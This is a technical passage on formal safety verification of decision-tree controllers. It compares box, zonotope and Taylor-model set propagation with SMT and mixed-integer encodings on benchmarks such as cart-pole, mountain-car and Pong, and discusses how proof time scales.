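A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A test splits it into two smaller boxes without losing precision. Precision is lost when the dynamics are applied, because a box cannot express that two variables depend on each other. For example, a square of side 1 that turns by 45° in each step is back where it began after eight steps. But the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45° has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so a verifier that boxes the result after each step has a square of side 16 after eight steps. This build-up is called the *wrapping effect*.

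A *zonotope* avoids this. It is the set of points formed by adding to a centre point a list of vectors, its generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon that looks the same after a half turn. Under a fixed action, linear dynamics map the centre and generators to new ones with no loss, so the turning square stays exact. But a split in the tree can cut a zonotope into pieces that are not zonotopes. For example, cutting a square that stands on its corner along a diagonal leaves two triangles, which do not look the same after a half turn, so the verifier has to enclose each in a larger zonotope.

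A *Taylor model* describes a set by a polynomial and an error interval. Schilling and colleagues give the example of the polynomial $x^2 - x + 1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with an error of up to 0.5 either way, which describes the interval from 0.25 to 3.5. Taylor models were accurate on the nonlinear equations of the quadrotor and the pendulum because polynomials can follow curved motion closely. When a test cuts a Taylor model, the tool replaces the model with its enclosing box and cuts the box. Schilling and colleagues call these cuts, and the approximation that follows them, the main source of error in their method.

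Cutting a set's bounding box instead of the set itself can lose precision, as a thin diagonal set shows. Suppose two variables x and y are equal and range from −1 to 1, so that the states form a line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The test $x \le 0$ should keep the lower half of the line, which fits in a 1-by-1 box. A tool that boxes the whole line first gets a 2-by-2 square, and the test cuts this to a 1-by-2 box. That box contains points such as (−1, 1), where x and y have opposite signs, and these may pass later tests that no real state would.

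Cuts can be even more wasteful when the controller transforms its inputs first. The acrobot's tree receives sines and cosines of the joint angles instead of the angles, so after a cut the tool has to translate each piece back into angles. If the transformation has no inverse, the tool keeps the whole uncut set for each piece, and then follows several copies of the same set under different actions.

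König and colleagues used zonotopes for mountain-car, because position and velocity depend strongly on each other, and boxes for cart-pole, because its policies switch actions often and so cuts are frequent. They capped each zonotope at 24 generators and enclosed the smallest ones in a box when a zonotope exceeded the cap.

Hybrid zonotopes avoid both losses if the dynamics are linear. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduced them for systems whose reachable sets branch, as a tree's do. They extend a zonotope with generators whose multipliers can only be −1 or 1, so one hybrid zonotope is a union of ordinary pieces, one for each combination of these multipliers. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) lists linear maps, intersections and unions as operations whose results a hybrid zonotope can represent exactly.

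The description grows only linearly with the number of steps. In the doubling example, a few dozen two-valued multipliers could describe 30 steps that would otherwise need a billion intervals. But the verifier still has to check whether any combination of multiplier values reaches an unsafe state, and each multiplier can double the number of combinations. The difficulty moves from storing the sets to this final check, a search over whole-number variables of the kind that MILP solvers perform.

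*Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) uses the format to propagate sets of states through the closed loop of a spacecraft controller that picks its actions by solving an optimisation problem. Bounded disturbances add no two-valued multipliers there, so the final check searches over the same number of multipliers with or without disturbances.

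### Five trees on a laptop

Schilling and colleagues tested their method on five trees, using a laptop with a 1.8 GHz processor and 32 GB of memory. All five proofs succeeded. The times in their results table, which are averages of ten runs, differ from those in the text, and the paper does not explain why.

| Tree | Nodes | Control steps | Time in the table | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
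| Quadrotor | 177 | 30 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 25 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 500 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 500 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain-car | 9 | 200 | 7 s | 16 s |

The quadrotor tree has 25 times as many nodes as the first acrobot tree. Its proof took slightly less time according to the table, but about four times as long according to the text. Neither figure fits a proof time that grows with tree size alone. However, the acrobot runs had 17 times as many steps, and the two systems have different equations, so five runs are too few to separate the effect of tree size from these other differences.

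The start sets were also small. For the quadrotor, only two of the six state variables varied at the start, by 0.05 either way, and the velocities were exactly zero. For the acrobot, the start set was a single point plus a rectangle 0.001 wide in each of the two joint angles, with both links at rest. Small sets seldom straddle a threshold, but the cart-pole box was wider and crossed one at the first decision.

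These experiments are the basis for the judgement that verification time depends more on the number of boundary crossings than on the size of the tree. That agrees with the formula above, where crossings multiply the number of sets and depth only adds tests to each descent. But Schilling and colleagues did not publish the number of crossings for any run, so readers cannot check how closely time and crossings are correlated.

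The quadrotor tree imitates a neural network that an earlier team had verified. To limit the approximation error, they split the start set into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes, for a total of at least 2 hours and 40 minutes. Verifying the tree took 6.5 minutes for the whole start set, by the slower of its two reported times. The network result dates from 2019, however, and tools for networks have become much faster since. In his 2023 talk, Schilling showed a newer tool that handled a 12-variable airplane model with a network controller in 7 seconds.

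The advantage of a method built for trees is easier to see in a second comparison, which used the same systems. A tree-controlled loop is a special case of a *hybrid automaton*, a standard model that combines differential equations with sudden switches. Schilling and colleagues rewrote each problem in this form, with one mode for each action and a switch from every mode to every other at the end of each control period. They then ran JuliaReach, a general tool for such automata that uses the same kind of Taylor models. On cart-pole it finished four of the 25 control periods in 22 seconds. In the fifth it had to cut a set for the first time, printed errors about numerical instability, and made no progress for several minutes until they stopped it. It got stuck at its first cut on the other problems too. (The paper does not say why the first cut on cart-pole came so late, since the start box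 already straddles a threshold.)

Both tools were given the same mathematical problem. For every switch, the general tool intersects the current set with a complicated condition. The tree-specific tool follows a set down the tree, usually finds that only one branch applies, and checks the tests only when the controller acts. So a time-out can result from how the problem was encoded, and a controller that one tool cannot verify may be easy for another.

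Schilling and colleagues also tried cart-pole with the pole hanging down at the start, so that the controller has to swing it up before balancing it, but they could not verify the tree. They do not say whether the sets multiplied, grew too wide or ran into some other limit. Swinging up takes the pole through a large range of angles and speeds, which gives the sets more room to spread and more thresholds to cross. They describe the five tasks on which they succeeded as relatively simple and not even needing a decision tree, so their results are weak evidence about trees for difficult tasks.

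### Two hundred steps on a graphics processor

The verifier in *VESPA* is more recent and built for longer horizons. König and colleagues ran it on trees of depth 7, which have up to 128 leaves, with a horizon of 200 steps. It works in discrete time and processes many sets in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). It uses 32-bit numbers and rounds every bound outwards, so a "safe" verdict also accounts for rounding errors. It never merges two sets into a larger one.

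| | Cart-pole | Mountain-car, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 2 |
| Set type | boxes | zonotopes |
| Start set | one box | 16,384 slices |
| GPU | NVIDIA H200 | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| Median time per verification | 180 s | 23 s |

On cart-pole, no tree passed all 200 steps. In the main experiment, which used trees from 12 training seeds, the verifier found a violation after a mean of 63.8 steps. This average leaves out the trees that were hardest to analyse. König and colleagues excluded another 13 seeds because the verifier ran out of memory before it found a violation, and the experiment needed a verdict to start from. After further training, the remaining trees were safe for longer, and most of their analyses also ended at the memory limit.

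A rough calculation shows that extra memory would help little. A box in four variables takes eight 32-bit numbers, or 32 bytes, so an H200 with 141 GB of memory can hold at most about 4.4 billion boxes. If a run begins with one box and fills this memory at step 93, the number of boxes has grown by 27% per step on average. At that rate, a GPU with twice the memory would reach only three steps further. Reaching step 200 would require slower growth or a verifier that can drop more sets.

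Schilling and colleagues' proof for all time is consistent with this. Their cart-pole tree has three leaves, and their proof omits the cart. König and colleagues also require the cart to stay within its bounds, so its position and velocity matter, and a set can be dropped only if another set covers it in all four variables. Their verifier also compares sets only within a single step, so it cannot detect when a step has added no new states, as a fixpoint check would.

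König and colleagues also verified each tree with and without its redundant branches. The two versions choose identical actions and differ only in size and layout. The mean number of safe steps was 63.5 for the pruned trees and 64.1 for the unpruned ones, and they attribute the difference to rounding near the thresholds. This suggests that branches which do not change the controller's behaviour hardly affect how many steps can be proved safe, though they do not report how many branches they pruned.

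### How much slack the boxes add

König and colleagues measured the median slack of at most 0.02% per step on cart-pole using 18,581 boxes taken at random from the verifications of seven trees. They moved each box forward one step and compared the result with the smallest box around the true result, which they estimated by dense sampling.

At that rate, 200 steps would widen a box by only 4%. But the comparison leaves out most of the wrapping effect, because it is between the verifier's box and the best possible box, not the true set, which may fill only part of that box. For the turning square, the excess measured this way would be zero at every step, even though the box doubles in area each time.

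Another of their experiments found a larger effect. For 18 cart-pole trees, they took the part of the start box that led to the first violation, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box stayed safe beyond the step at which the original had failed, so the original violation at that step was a false alarm and the slack had reduced the number of steps that could be proved safe. The loop may still fail at a later step, and simulation found real failures for some of the trees in their study.

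Smaller start sets help because each can be enclosed more tightly and is more likely to lie entirely on one side of a threshold when the controller acts. Schilling and colleagues also recommend splitting the start set when a method cuts too often, ideally into subsets small enough that, in a given step, either all of a subset's states cross a threshold or none do.

This can work well on mountain-car. The car starts at rest, so the start set varies only in position, from −0.6 to −0.4. König and colleagues cut this interval into 16,384 equal slices, each about 0.000012 wide, and verified each slice for 200 steps. After their training loop adjusted the trees, 53 of 60 runs produced a proof for the entire interval. Schilling and colleagues' mountain-car proof covered starting positions from −0.505 to −0.445, which is 30% of that interval, though for a version of the task with three discrete actions.

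False alarms were rare on mountain-car. König and colleagues measured them using a coarser division into 1,024 slices for each of six trees. At most 39 of these 6,144 slices could have gone unproved because the computed sets were too loose.

Cart-pole's start set is harder to divide because it varies in four variables. Cutting each variable as finely as the mountain-car position would give $16{,}384^4$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, boxes. Even ten cuts per variable, or 11 parts each, give 14,641 boxes. The number of boxes in a uniform grid is the product of the parts along each variable, and the number of state variables increases the computation most steeply through this product.

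A verifier can save some of this work by splitting the start set only where the computed set is too loose. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes a way to do this for neural network controllers, and it carries over to trees because it treats the step-by-step analysis as a black box. It simulates sample runs to estimate the true reachable set, then analyses the whole start set. It picks the part whose computed set extends furthest beyond the sampled estimate, cuts that part in half, analyses both halves and repeats. A part whose computed set already lies within the estimate needs no further cuts. The verifier can analyse the parts one at a time, and each needs less memory than the whole start set. But it then cannot drop a set from one part when that set lies inside a set from another, and on a system like the doubling example it would repeat the same work for every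 part.

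## Encoding the loop as a logical formula for an SMT solver

A set-based verifier works forward from the start set, enclosing everything the loop can do. An SMT solver can answer the same question by searching for a run that starts in the allowed set, follows the controller and the dynamics, and violates the safety claim. If no such run exists, the claim holds. Bastani and colleagues used this approach in 2018 with Z3, a widely used SMT solver.

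### Writing out every step

The formula needs a separate copy of the state and the action for each step, $s_0, \dots, s_T$ and $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$. Writing out these copies is called *unrolling*. The formula then joins four parts with "and":

$$
\begin{aligned}
&s_0 \in S_0 && \text{the run starts in the allowed set}\\
&s_t \in R_\ell \Rightarrow u_t = a_\ell && \text{for every leaf } \ell \text{ and every step } t < T\\
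&s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t) && \text{for every step } t < T\\
&s_1 \notin S_{safe} \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } s_T \notin S_{safe} && \text{some step is unsafe}
\end{aligned}
$$

$R_\ell$ is the region of leaf $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ is its action. For the three-leaf cart-pole tree, the second leaf at step 4 gives the implication "if θ₄ > −0.014 and ω₄ ≤ −0.201, then u₄ = left".

The last part is the negation of the safety claim. If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, this proves that no run can fail within T steps. If it finds values that satisfy the formula, those values describe a failing run from start to finish. For a claim that every run reaches a goal, the last part instead requires the state to be outside the goal set at every step.

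The formula must join the leaf implications with "and". Bastani and colleagues print "or", which taken literally allows any next state, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false and every state lies outside at least one region. The solver would then always find a "failure". Z3 returned proofs, so their code presumably used "and".

The opposite mistake, letting two leaf regions with different actions overlap on a threshold, is more dangerous. No run can pass through the overlap, so the solver silently ignores those states. An empty start set also makes every claim provable. A quick test is to delete the last part of the formula and check that the rest is satisfiable. This catches an empty start set but not an overlap that excludes only a few states.

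### A small formula with many cases

For a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $d$ over a horizon of $T$ steps, the formula has $T \times L$ leaf implications, each with at most $d$ tests. The quadrotor tree has 89 leaves and depth 10, so a horizon of 30 steps gives 2,670 implications and at most 26,700 tests. Many of these tests repeat because leaves share parts of their paths. The tree has 88 inner nodes, so there are only 88 × 30 = 2,640 different comparisons. Solvers can load a formula of this size almost instantly.

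The solver may have to consider up to $89^{30} \approx 3 \times 10^{58}$ histories of leaves. Doubling the horizon doubles the length of the formula but squares the number of histories, to about $10^{117}$. The length of the formula is therefore a poor predictor of solving time.

### How the solver searches

An SMT solver for linear arithmetic combines two programs. A SAT solver guesses which comparisons in the formula are true and which are false, and a second program checks whether the resulting inequalities can all hold at once. For a tree controller with linear dynamics, deciding every comparison picks one leaf per step, and each leaf fixes an action. This leaves a system of linear inequalities, which is easy to solve. Chang and colleagues built a solver of this kind by connecting Z3's SAT solver to Gurobi, an optimisation package.

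When the inequalities contradict each other, the second program returns a subset of them that is contradictory on its own. The solver adds a rule to the formula that forbids this combination, then continues searching. This is called *conflict learning*. Rules that mention fewer comparisons are more useful because they exclude more histories.

The controller from the previous section pushes the state towards zero, with $u = +1$ if $x \le 0$ and $-1$ otherwise. The state updates as $x' = x + 0.3u$, and the start set is [−0.2, 0.1]. Suppose we want to verify that $x$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for 10 steps. We write N for a step at which $x \le 0$ and P for a step at which $x > 0$. A history is a sequence of 10 of these letters, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ histories.

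Suppose the solver guesses N at both step 0 and step 1. The start set requires $x_0 \ge -0.2$, so after the push $x_1 \ge 0.1$, which contradicts $x_1 \le 0$. The contradiction involves only the start set and two tests, so no later choice can remove it. The learned rule "not N at both step 0 and step 1" removes 256 of the 1,024 histories. With a horizon of 30 steps, it would remove 268 million of about 1.07 billion. A mirror-image rule forbids P at both steps.

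Later conflicts span three steps. After N and then P, the two pushes cancel and the state returns to its earlier value, which was at most zero, so another P is impossible. Likewise, another N is impossible after P and then N. The solver may have to learn these two rules separately for each of the eight places where three consecutive steps fit, which makes 16 rules, or 18 with the first two. Only two histories remain, NPNP… and PNPN…. In each of them the solver still has to refute $x_t > 0.5$ and $x_t < -0.5$ for 10 steps, which takes at most 40 more conflicts. The proof therefore needs at most 58 conflicts, and the same count for 30 steps gives 178.

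In the doubling system, $x' = 2x - u$ with $u = +1$ if $x > 0$ and $-1$ otherwise, all $2^T$ histories occur, so no rule about the tests alone can exclude any of them. Suppose the solver is searching for a run with $x_{30} > 1$. If $x_{29} \le 0$, then $x_{30} = 2x_{29} + 1 \le 1$, a contradiction that rules out half of all histories at once. If $x_{29} > 0$, then $x_{30} = 2x_{29} - 1 > 1$ requires $x_{29} > 1$, and the same argument applies one step earlier. Repeating it back to the start set takes 31 conflicts in total. A set-based verifier needed its containment check to handle this system, but the solver can do without one as long as it finds these short contradictions.

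### Why a few more steps can cause a time-out

Those examples are easy because a few tests are enough for a contradiction. Loops are hard when almost every test matters. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) built such loops in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. Their system has two state variables. One stores a step counter and a running total, and the other stores digits that record which numbers to include. At each step the system reads the next digit and either adds the next number or skips it. The question is whether the total can end at the target.

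While several choices are still open, the linear inequalities seldom contradict each other, because the remaining numbers might still bring the total to the target. The solver may have to fix nearly all the choices before it reaches a contradiction, and the rule it then learns excludes very few histories. Bazille and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for two or more state variables, with the horizon counted in steps. Their result requires the system to be continuous and piecewise linear, so it does not directly cover trees, which make the dynamics discontinuous.

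For a tree ensemble with few inputs, the cost of an exact check is polynomial in the number of trees. A closed loop has no such guarantee, even with few state variables, because one variable can store a long list of choices in its digits and the dynamics can extract them one at a time.

Controllers used in practice presumably lie between these extremes. How many steps a solver can handle depends on how much each added step multiplies the run time, which can't be predicted from the formula's length. If every added step triples the run time, a proof that takes 5 seconds at some horizon takes 20 minutes with 5 more steps and 82 hours with 10 more. At a factor of 1.5, the proof with 10 more steps takes just under 5 minutes.

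Chang and colleagues reached such a limit on mountain-car with a tree of only three leaves. They tried to verify that the car reaches the top of the hill when it starts at rest anywhere in an interval of positions 0.01 wide. Beyond 64 steps, the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. For the network from which they had built the tree, the limit was 38 steps. The two controllers choose the same action in every state, so the difference must come from the encoding. In a small example they give with the same layout, the network needs three either-or conditions per step and the tree needs two. On that count, the formulas at the limit contained 114 conditions for the network and 128 for the tree. These totals are close enough to suggest that the number of conditions may determine the limit, but this is only one pair of controllers.

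On cart-pole, none of their controllers, tree or network, got past 10 steps within the same time limit. Set propagation did much better at the time. Schilling and colleagues' mountain-car proof, also from 2023, covered 200 control steps of a five-leaf tree in at most 16 seconds. The trees, start sets and models differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but those differences don't obviously explain such a large gap. A set-based verifier always works forward in time, so it has computed where the loop can be before it handles the next decision. An SMT solver can guess the leaf at step 40 before it has settled step 1, and the inequalities for step 40 then constrain very little.

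Run times can also be erratic. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) reports SMT checks of a single prediction by a tree ensemble, with no loop. For two of its three properties, each additional level of depth multiplied the average time per solver call by 10 to 100. At depth 5, one property took about 70 hours in total, at 46 seconds per call, which implies roughly 5,500 calls. But in some cases the time fell when the formula grew, and in others it rose suddenly, so two or three timings are a poor basis for a forecast.

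### What nonlinear dynamics add

So far, fixing a leaf for every step has left a linear system. The equations of cart-pole contain the sine and cosine of the pole's angle and the square of its angular velocity, and mountain-car's contain the cosine of three times the position. These terms keep the problem nonlinear even after the solver has chosen every leaf. Unrolling also adds new state variables at each step, so 10 steps of cart-pole have 44, linked by nonlinear equations. Complete methods for polynomial constraints have a worst-case running time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If the formulas contain sines over an unbounded range, no algorithm can decide every formula.

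Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of the cart-pole dynamics, which keeps the search easy. To prove properties of the true dynamics, they suggest bounding them above and below with piecewise linear functions, but they leave this to future work. One linear piece can be enough for the sine alone. While the pole leans less than 12°, the sine of its angle in radians is within 0.0016 of the angle itself, so the formula can use this bound in place of the sine. The solver may then choose the most harmful error at each step, and can therefore report a failure that the real system never shows.

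Finer bounds need several pieces, and each piece is a separate case. With four pieces per step, the three-leaf tree has 12 cases per step instead of 3, and over 10 steps the number of histories rises from 59,049 to $6 \times 10^{10}$. A third option is a solver such as dReal, which accepts sines directly but decides formulas only up to a small tolerance. An "unsatisfiable" result is still a proof, but a "satisfiable" one may be true only of a slightly altered formula.

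### Two loop proofs from 2018

The toy Pong game of Bastani and colleagues avoids the difficulty because its physics are piecewise linear. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves a paddle along the bottom. The five state variables are the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The ball moves 1 to 2 units vertically per step, so a full trip down and up takes at most 40 steps.

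The claim is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within those 40 steps. The same argument applies again after each return, so a bounded formula is enough to prove that the controller never loses. Bastani and colleagues simplified the query further by considering only balls that start out moving down and asking only whether the ball is moving up at the end.

The tree, which had 31 nodes and 16 leaves, had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a failure. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The original network didn't have this flaw, though nobody checked it for other flaws. Bastani and colleagues studied the failing run, found a region of states where the tree's action was clearly bad, and added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. Separately, they kept the original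 tree and made the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved both versions correct, and every query ran in just under 5 seconds.

A tree with 16 leaves allows about $10^{48}$ sequences of leaves over 40 steps, before counting the bounces, so the solver must have ruled out nearly all of them in large groups. It could probably do this because the paddle cannot affect the ball until they meet. The ball's path down the screen therefore depends only on its starting values, which leaves the controller very little to influence.

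The cart-pole proof is less informative about scaling. Its tree has 3 nodes, 2 of them leaves, and scored perfectly on a task that also required moving the cart to the right. With all four state variables starting between −0.05 and 0.05, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within its limit for 10 steps of the linearised system. But two leaves over 10 steps allow only 1,024 histories, so a program that solved one small linear system per history could also have completed the proof. The result therefore does not show that conflict learning scales to longer runs.

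### Larger controllers on the same ten steps

*MoËT* checks the same cart-pole property on bigger controllers, which are mixtures of trees. A *gating function* computes one weighted sum of the state variables for each tree, and the tree with the largest sum chooses the action. In training, the gating function passes these sums through exponentials, which SMT solvers handle badly. Exponentials preserve order, so the formula can omit them and compare the sums directly, using only linear inequalities. The solver treats a test on a weighted sum like any other linear inequality, whereas a set-based verifier that uses boxes has to approximate the boundary the test creates.

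All the policies passed verification, which ran on a laptop with a 2.8 GHz processor. With 2 trees, verification took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds, depending on their depth. With 8 trees, it took up to 336 seconds, about 29 times the longest time with 2 trees. Depth had a visible effect on the time when there were few trees, but the effect shrank as the number of trees grew.

The gating function may explain part of this. Finding the largest of 8 sums takes 28 pairwise comparisons per step, compared with 1 for 2 sums, and each comparison can involve all four state variables. Over 10 steps, that is 280 comparisons instead of 10. An extra level of depth adds tests on single variables, and many of the new leaves probably lie outside the small region that the pole can reach in 10 steps. If this is right, a designer who wants a fast SMT proof should prefer one deeper tree to a mixture, although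 *MoËT* doesn't test that directly.

### What nobody has measured

These results vary either the controller or the horizon, and never both.

| Work | Controller | Steps | Dynamics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, toy Pong | 16 leaves | up to 40 | piecewise linear, exact | under 5 s |
| Bastani and colleagues, cart-pole | 2 leaves | 10 | linear approximation | 1.5 s |
| *MoËT*, cart-pole | 2 trees | 10 | linear approximation | 5.5–11.7 s |
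| *MoËT*, cart-pole | 8 trees | 10 | linear approximation | up to 336 s |
| Chang and colleagues, mountain-car | 3 leaves | more than 64 | mountain-car model | over 60,000 s |

No study appears to have systematically varied the number of leaves and steps in SMT proofs of tree-controlled loops. The rows also differ in the system, claim, solver and computer, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of leaves or steps. The toy Pong tree has more leaves than the mountain-car tree but was far easier to verify, so leaf count alone does not determine difficulty.

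Recent work has not filled the gap. König and colleagues (2026) still cite 10 steps as the longest horizon of earlier cart-pole proofs for tree policies, and their own verifier propagates sets of states. The two SMT-type tools in Marzari and colleagues' table of verification methods both check a neural network one decision at a time. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) combines an SMT solver with decision-tree policies, but it searches for a tree that works across a set of random environments rather than proving a given tree safe. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports automated proofs of three safety specifications for 174 control programs that language models wrote for a steel rolling mill. Those controllers are code, so the proofs do not add to the count for trees.

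Anyone with a particular tree can run the missing sweep by solving the formula for a horizon of 1 step, then 2, then 3, and recording the times. Every "unsatisfiable" answer is a proof for that horizon, so the earlier results still hold if a longer horizon times out. If the time grows by a steady factor over five or six horizons, that factor gives a rough idea of the horizon at which the solver will time out. Repeating the sweep with a smaller tree for the same system shows whether removing leaves lowers the factor or only shifts the curve of time against horizon.

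## Encoding the loop as a mixed-integer program

An SMT solver determines whether a failing run exists. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) encodes the same unrolled steps but maximizes a quantity, such as the pole's angle at step 10, over all runs from the allowed starts. If the maximum is below the limit, no run breaks the limit at that step, and the difference is the safety margin. All constraints of a MILP are linear, and some of its variables must be integers, here 0 or 1.

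### One variable per leaf and step

For each step $t$ and leaf $\ell$, let $z_{t,\ell}$ be 1 if the run is in leaf $\ell$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The leaf's box runs from $b_{\ell,i}$ to $c_{\ell,i}$ in state variable $i$, and its action is $a_\ell$. The constraints for one step are

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\textstyle\sum_\ell z_{t,\ell} = 1 && \text{the run is in exactly one leaf}\\
&\textstyle\sum_\ell b_{\ell,i}\, z_{t,\ell} \;\le\; s_{t,i} \;\le\; \sum_\ell c_{\ell,i}\, z_{t,\ell} && \text{the state lies in that leaf's box}\\
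&u_t = \textstyle\sum_\ell a_\ell\, z_{t,\ell} && \text{the action is that leaf's action}\\
&s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t && \text{linear dynamics}
\end{aligned}
$$

When one $z$ is 1 and the others are 0, each sum reduces to a single term. Suppose the angle of the cart-pole stays between −0.21 and 0.21. The lower bound on the angle in the three-leaf tree is then $-0.21 z_1 - 0.014 z_2 - 0.014 z_3$, which is −0.014 if the run is in the second or third leaf. The actions $a_\ell$ are fixed numbers, so the action is a linear function of the variables.

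The quadrotor tree over 30 steps needs 2,670 of these 0/1 variables, one for each leaf implication in the SMT formula. With six state variables, it needs only 13 constraints per step, not counting those for the action and the dynamics.

Every box needs finite edges, even where the tree sets no limit. These edges are an assumption about where the state can go. If they are too narrow, the program excludes runs that go further, and its maximum is too low. For variables that the safety claim limits, the safe set can supply the edges at every step before the current one if the verifier checks the steps in order, because a run that left the safe set earlier would have shown up in the maximum for that earlier step. Other variables, such as velocities, need bounds from the dynamics.

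A MILP has no strict inequalities, so neighbouring boxes share an edge, and a state exactly on a threshold may take either leaf's action. This overlap adds runs to the MILP, so the worst result is a false alarm at the threshold, whereas a similar overlap in the SMT formula removes runs.

### Leaves that hold a formula

Some trees store a linear law $u = K_\ell s + k_\ell$ in each leaf instead of a constant. Multiplying that law by $z_\ell$ gives a product of two variables, which a MILP does not accept. The usual replacement is a pair of inequalities for each leaf, with a large constant $M$:

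$$-M(1 - z_\ell) \;\le\; u - K_\ell s - k_\ell \;\le\; M(1 - z_\ell).$$

For the chosen leaf both ends are 0, so the law must hold exactly. For every other leaf, $M$ must be large enough that the inequalities exclude nothing. But an unnecessarily large $M$ causes numerical errors. For example, if a solver accepts 0.99999 as 1 and $M$ is 1,000, the law may be off by 0.01, which is about 70% of the cart-pole threshold of 0.014.

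An older encoding avoids $M$ by giving every leaf its own copy of the state, which is zero unless the run is in that leaf. The action is a linear function of the copies. By the formulas in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023), this encoding has 720 variables and 1,342 constraints per step for 89 leaves, six state variables and a single-number output, compared with 96 variables and 13 constraints for the compact version above. Biggs and Perakis add that encodings of this kind often solve slowly in practice because so many of the copies are zero.

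### One variable per test

The other common encoding uses a 0/1 variable for every test in the tree. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses it to find the smallest change to an input that flips an ensemble's prediction, and *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) uses it to find the input with the highest predicted value. The variable for the test $x \le 3$ is 1 if the test is true. If it is 1, the variable for $x \le 5$ must be 1 too. Enforcing this takes one inequality per neighbouring pair of thresholds. Two inequalities per inner node force the leaf variables on the wrong side of the test to 0. The leaf variables can then be continuous, because the tests determine their values.

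Over 30 steps, the quadrotor tree needs at most 2,640 test variables (fewer if a threshold repeats), compared with 2,670 leaf variables. The encodings differ more in how the solver's search proceeds. Setting a leaf variable to 1 fixes the tree's decision at that step, but setting it to 0 rules out only one of the 89 leaves. Branching on a test near the middle of an input's range divides the leaves more evenly, and the ordering inequalities also fix the results of other tests on that input.

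The encodings of Kantchelian and colleagues and of Mišić can leave out the exact input, because a tree's output depends only on which thresholds the input lies between. In a closed loop, the next state depends on the exact current state, so the per-test encoding needs two more inequalities per state variable to link the variable's value to the tests on it.

### What the linear relaxation allows

Letting the 0/1 variables take any value between 0 and 1 turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program, called its *linear relaxation*, which is quick to solve. Every real run still satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true one. A relaxed maximum under the limit therefore proves that no run exceeds the limit.

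The system that pushes its state towards zero, $x' = x + 0.3u$ with $u = +1$ if $x \le 0$ and $-1$ otherwise, shows how much the relaxation can add. With $x$ between −1 and 1, the leaves are the intervals [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and the constraints are

$$z_1 + z_2 = 1, \qquad -z_1 \le x \le z_2, \qquad u = z_1 - z_2.$$

At $x = 0.5$ the true action is −1 and the next state is 0.2. The relaxation only requires $z_2 \ge 0.5$, so it allows any $u$ from −1 to 0 and any next state from 0.2 to 0.5. When $u = 0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both one half, so the two actions cancel and the state does not change.

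Biggs and Perakis proved that the one-variable-per-leaf encoding of a single tree is *ideal*, meaning that every corner of the relaxed region has only 0s and 1s. The linear program therefore finds the exact maximum of the tree's output. But they also show that adding one linear constraint on the inputs can create fractional corners. In a loop, the dynamics and the start set add such constraints at every step.

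The excess builds up as each relaxed range feeds the next step. From $x_0 = 0.5$ the ranges are:

| Step | True state | Range in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.34 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.44 to 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.1 | −0.50 to 0.5 |

The range then stays between −0.5 and 0.5 permanently. With wider boxes that assume only that $x$ lies between −10 and 10, the relaxation allows $u$ up to 0.9 at $x = 0.5$ and states up to 2.6 after ten steps. If a second pass uses the proven range of −0.5 to 0.5 as the edges of the boxes, the relaxed state never exceeds 0.3 after the first step.

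### Branch and bound

When the relaxed maximum is above the limit, the solver looks for a 0/1 variable with a fractional value. It makes two copies of the problem, with the variable fixed at 0 in one and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxation of each. It drops any copy that has no solution or whose maximum is below the limit, and splits the rest again. This method is called *branch and bound*. A solution in which every 0/1 variable is 0 or 1 is a run of the encoded loop, and it is a counterexample if it breaks the limit.

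The number of splits depends on how tight the claim is. An example is a proof about $x_{10}$, again starting from $x_0 = 0.5$, with the boxes from −1 to 1.

The relaxation alone proves $x_{10} \le 0.5$, so the solver never splits. Proving $x_{10} \le 0.4$ needs only one split, on the decision at step 9. If the controller pushes left there, $x_{10}$ is at most 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and if it pushes right, $x_9$ is at most 0 and $x_{10}$ at most 0.3. A solver that instead fixes the decisions in order from step 0 needs eight splits for the same proof.

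The claim $x_{10} \le 0.25$ is also true, but the solver must split on every step from 1 to 9, whatever order it chooses. If it leaves out step 5, for example, the relaxation can move $x_5 = 0.2$ to $x_6 = 0.28$ with a fractional push. With integer decisions at the later steps, the state then alternates between −0.02 and 0.28 and reaches 0.28 at step 10. For a horizon of 30 steps, the solver needs at least 29 splits.

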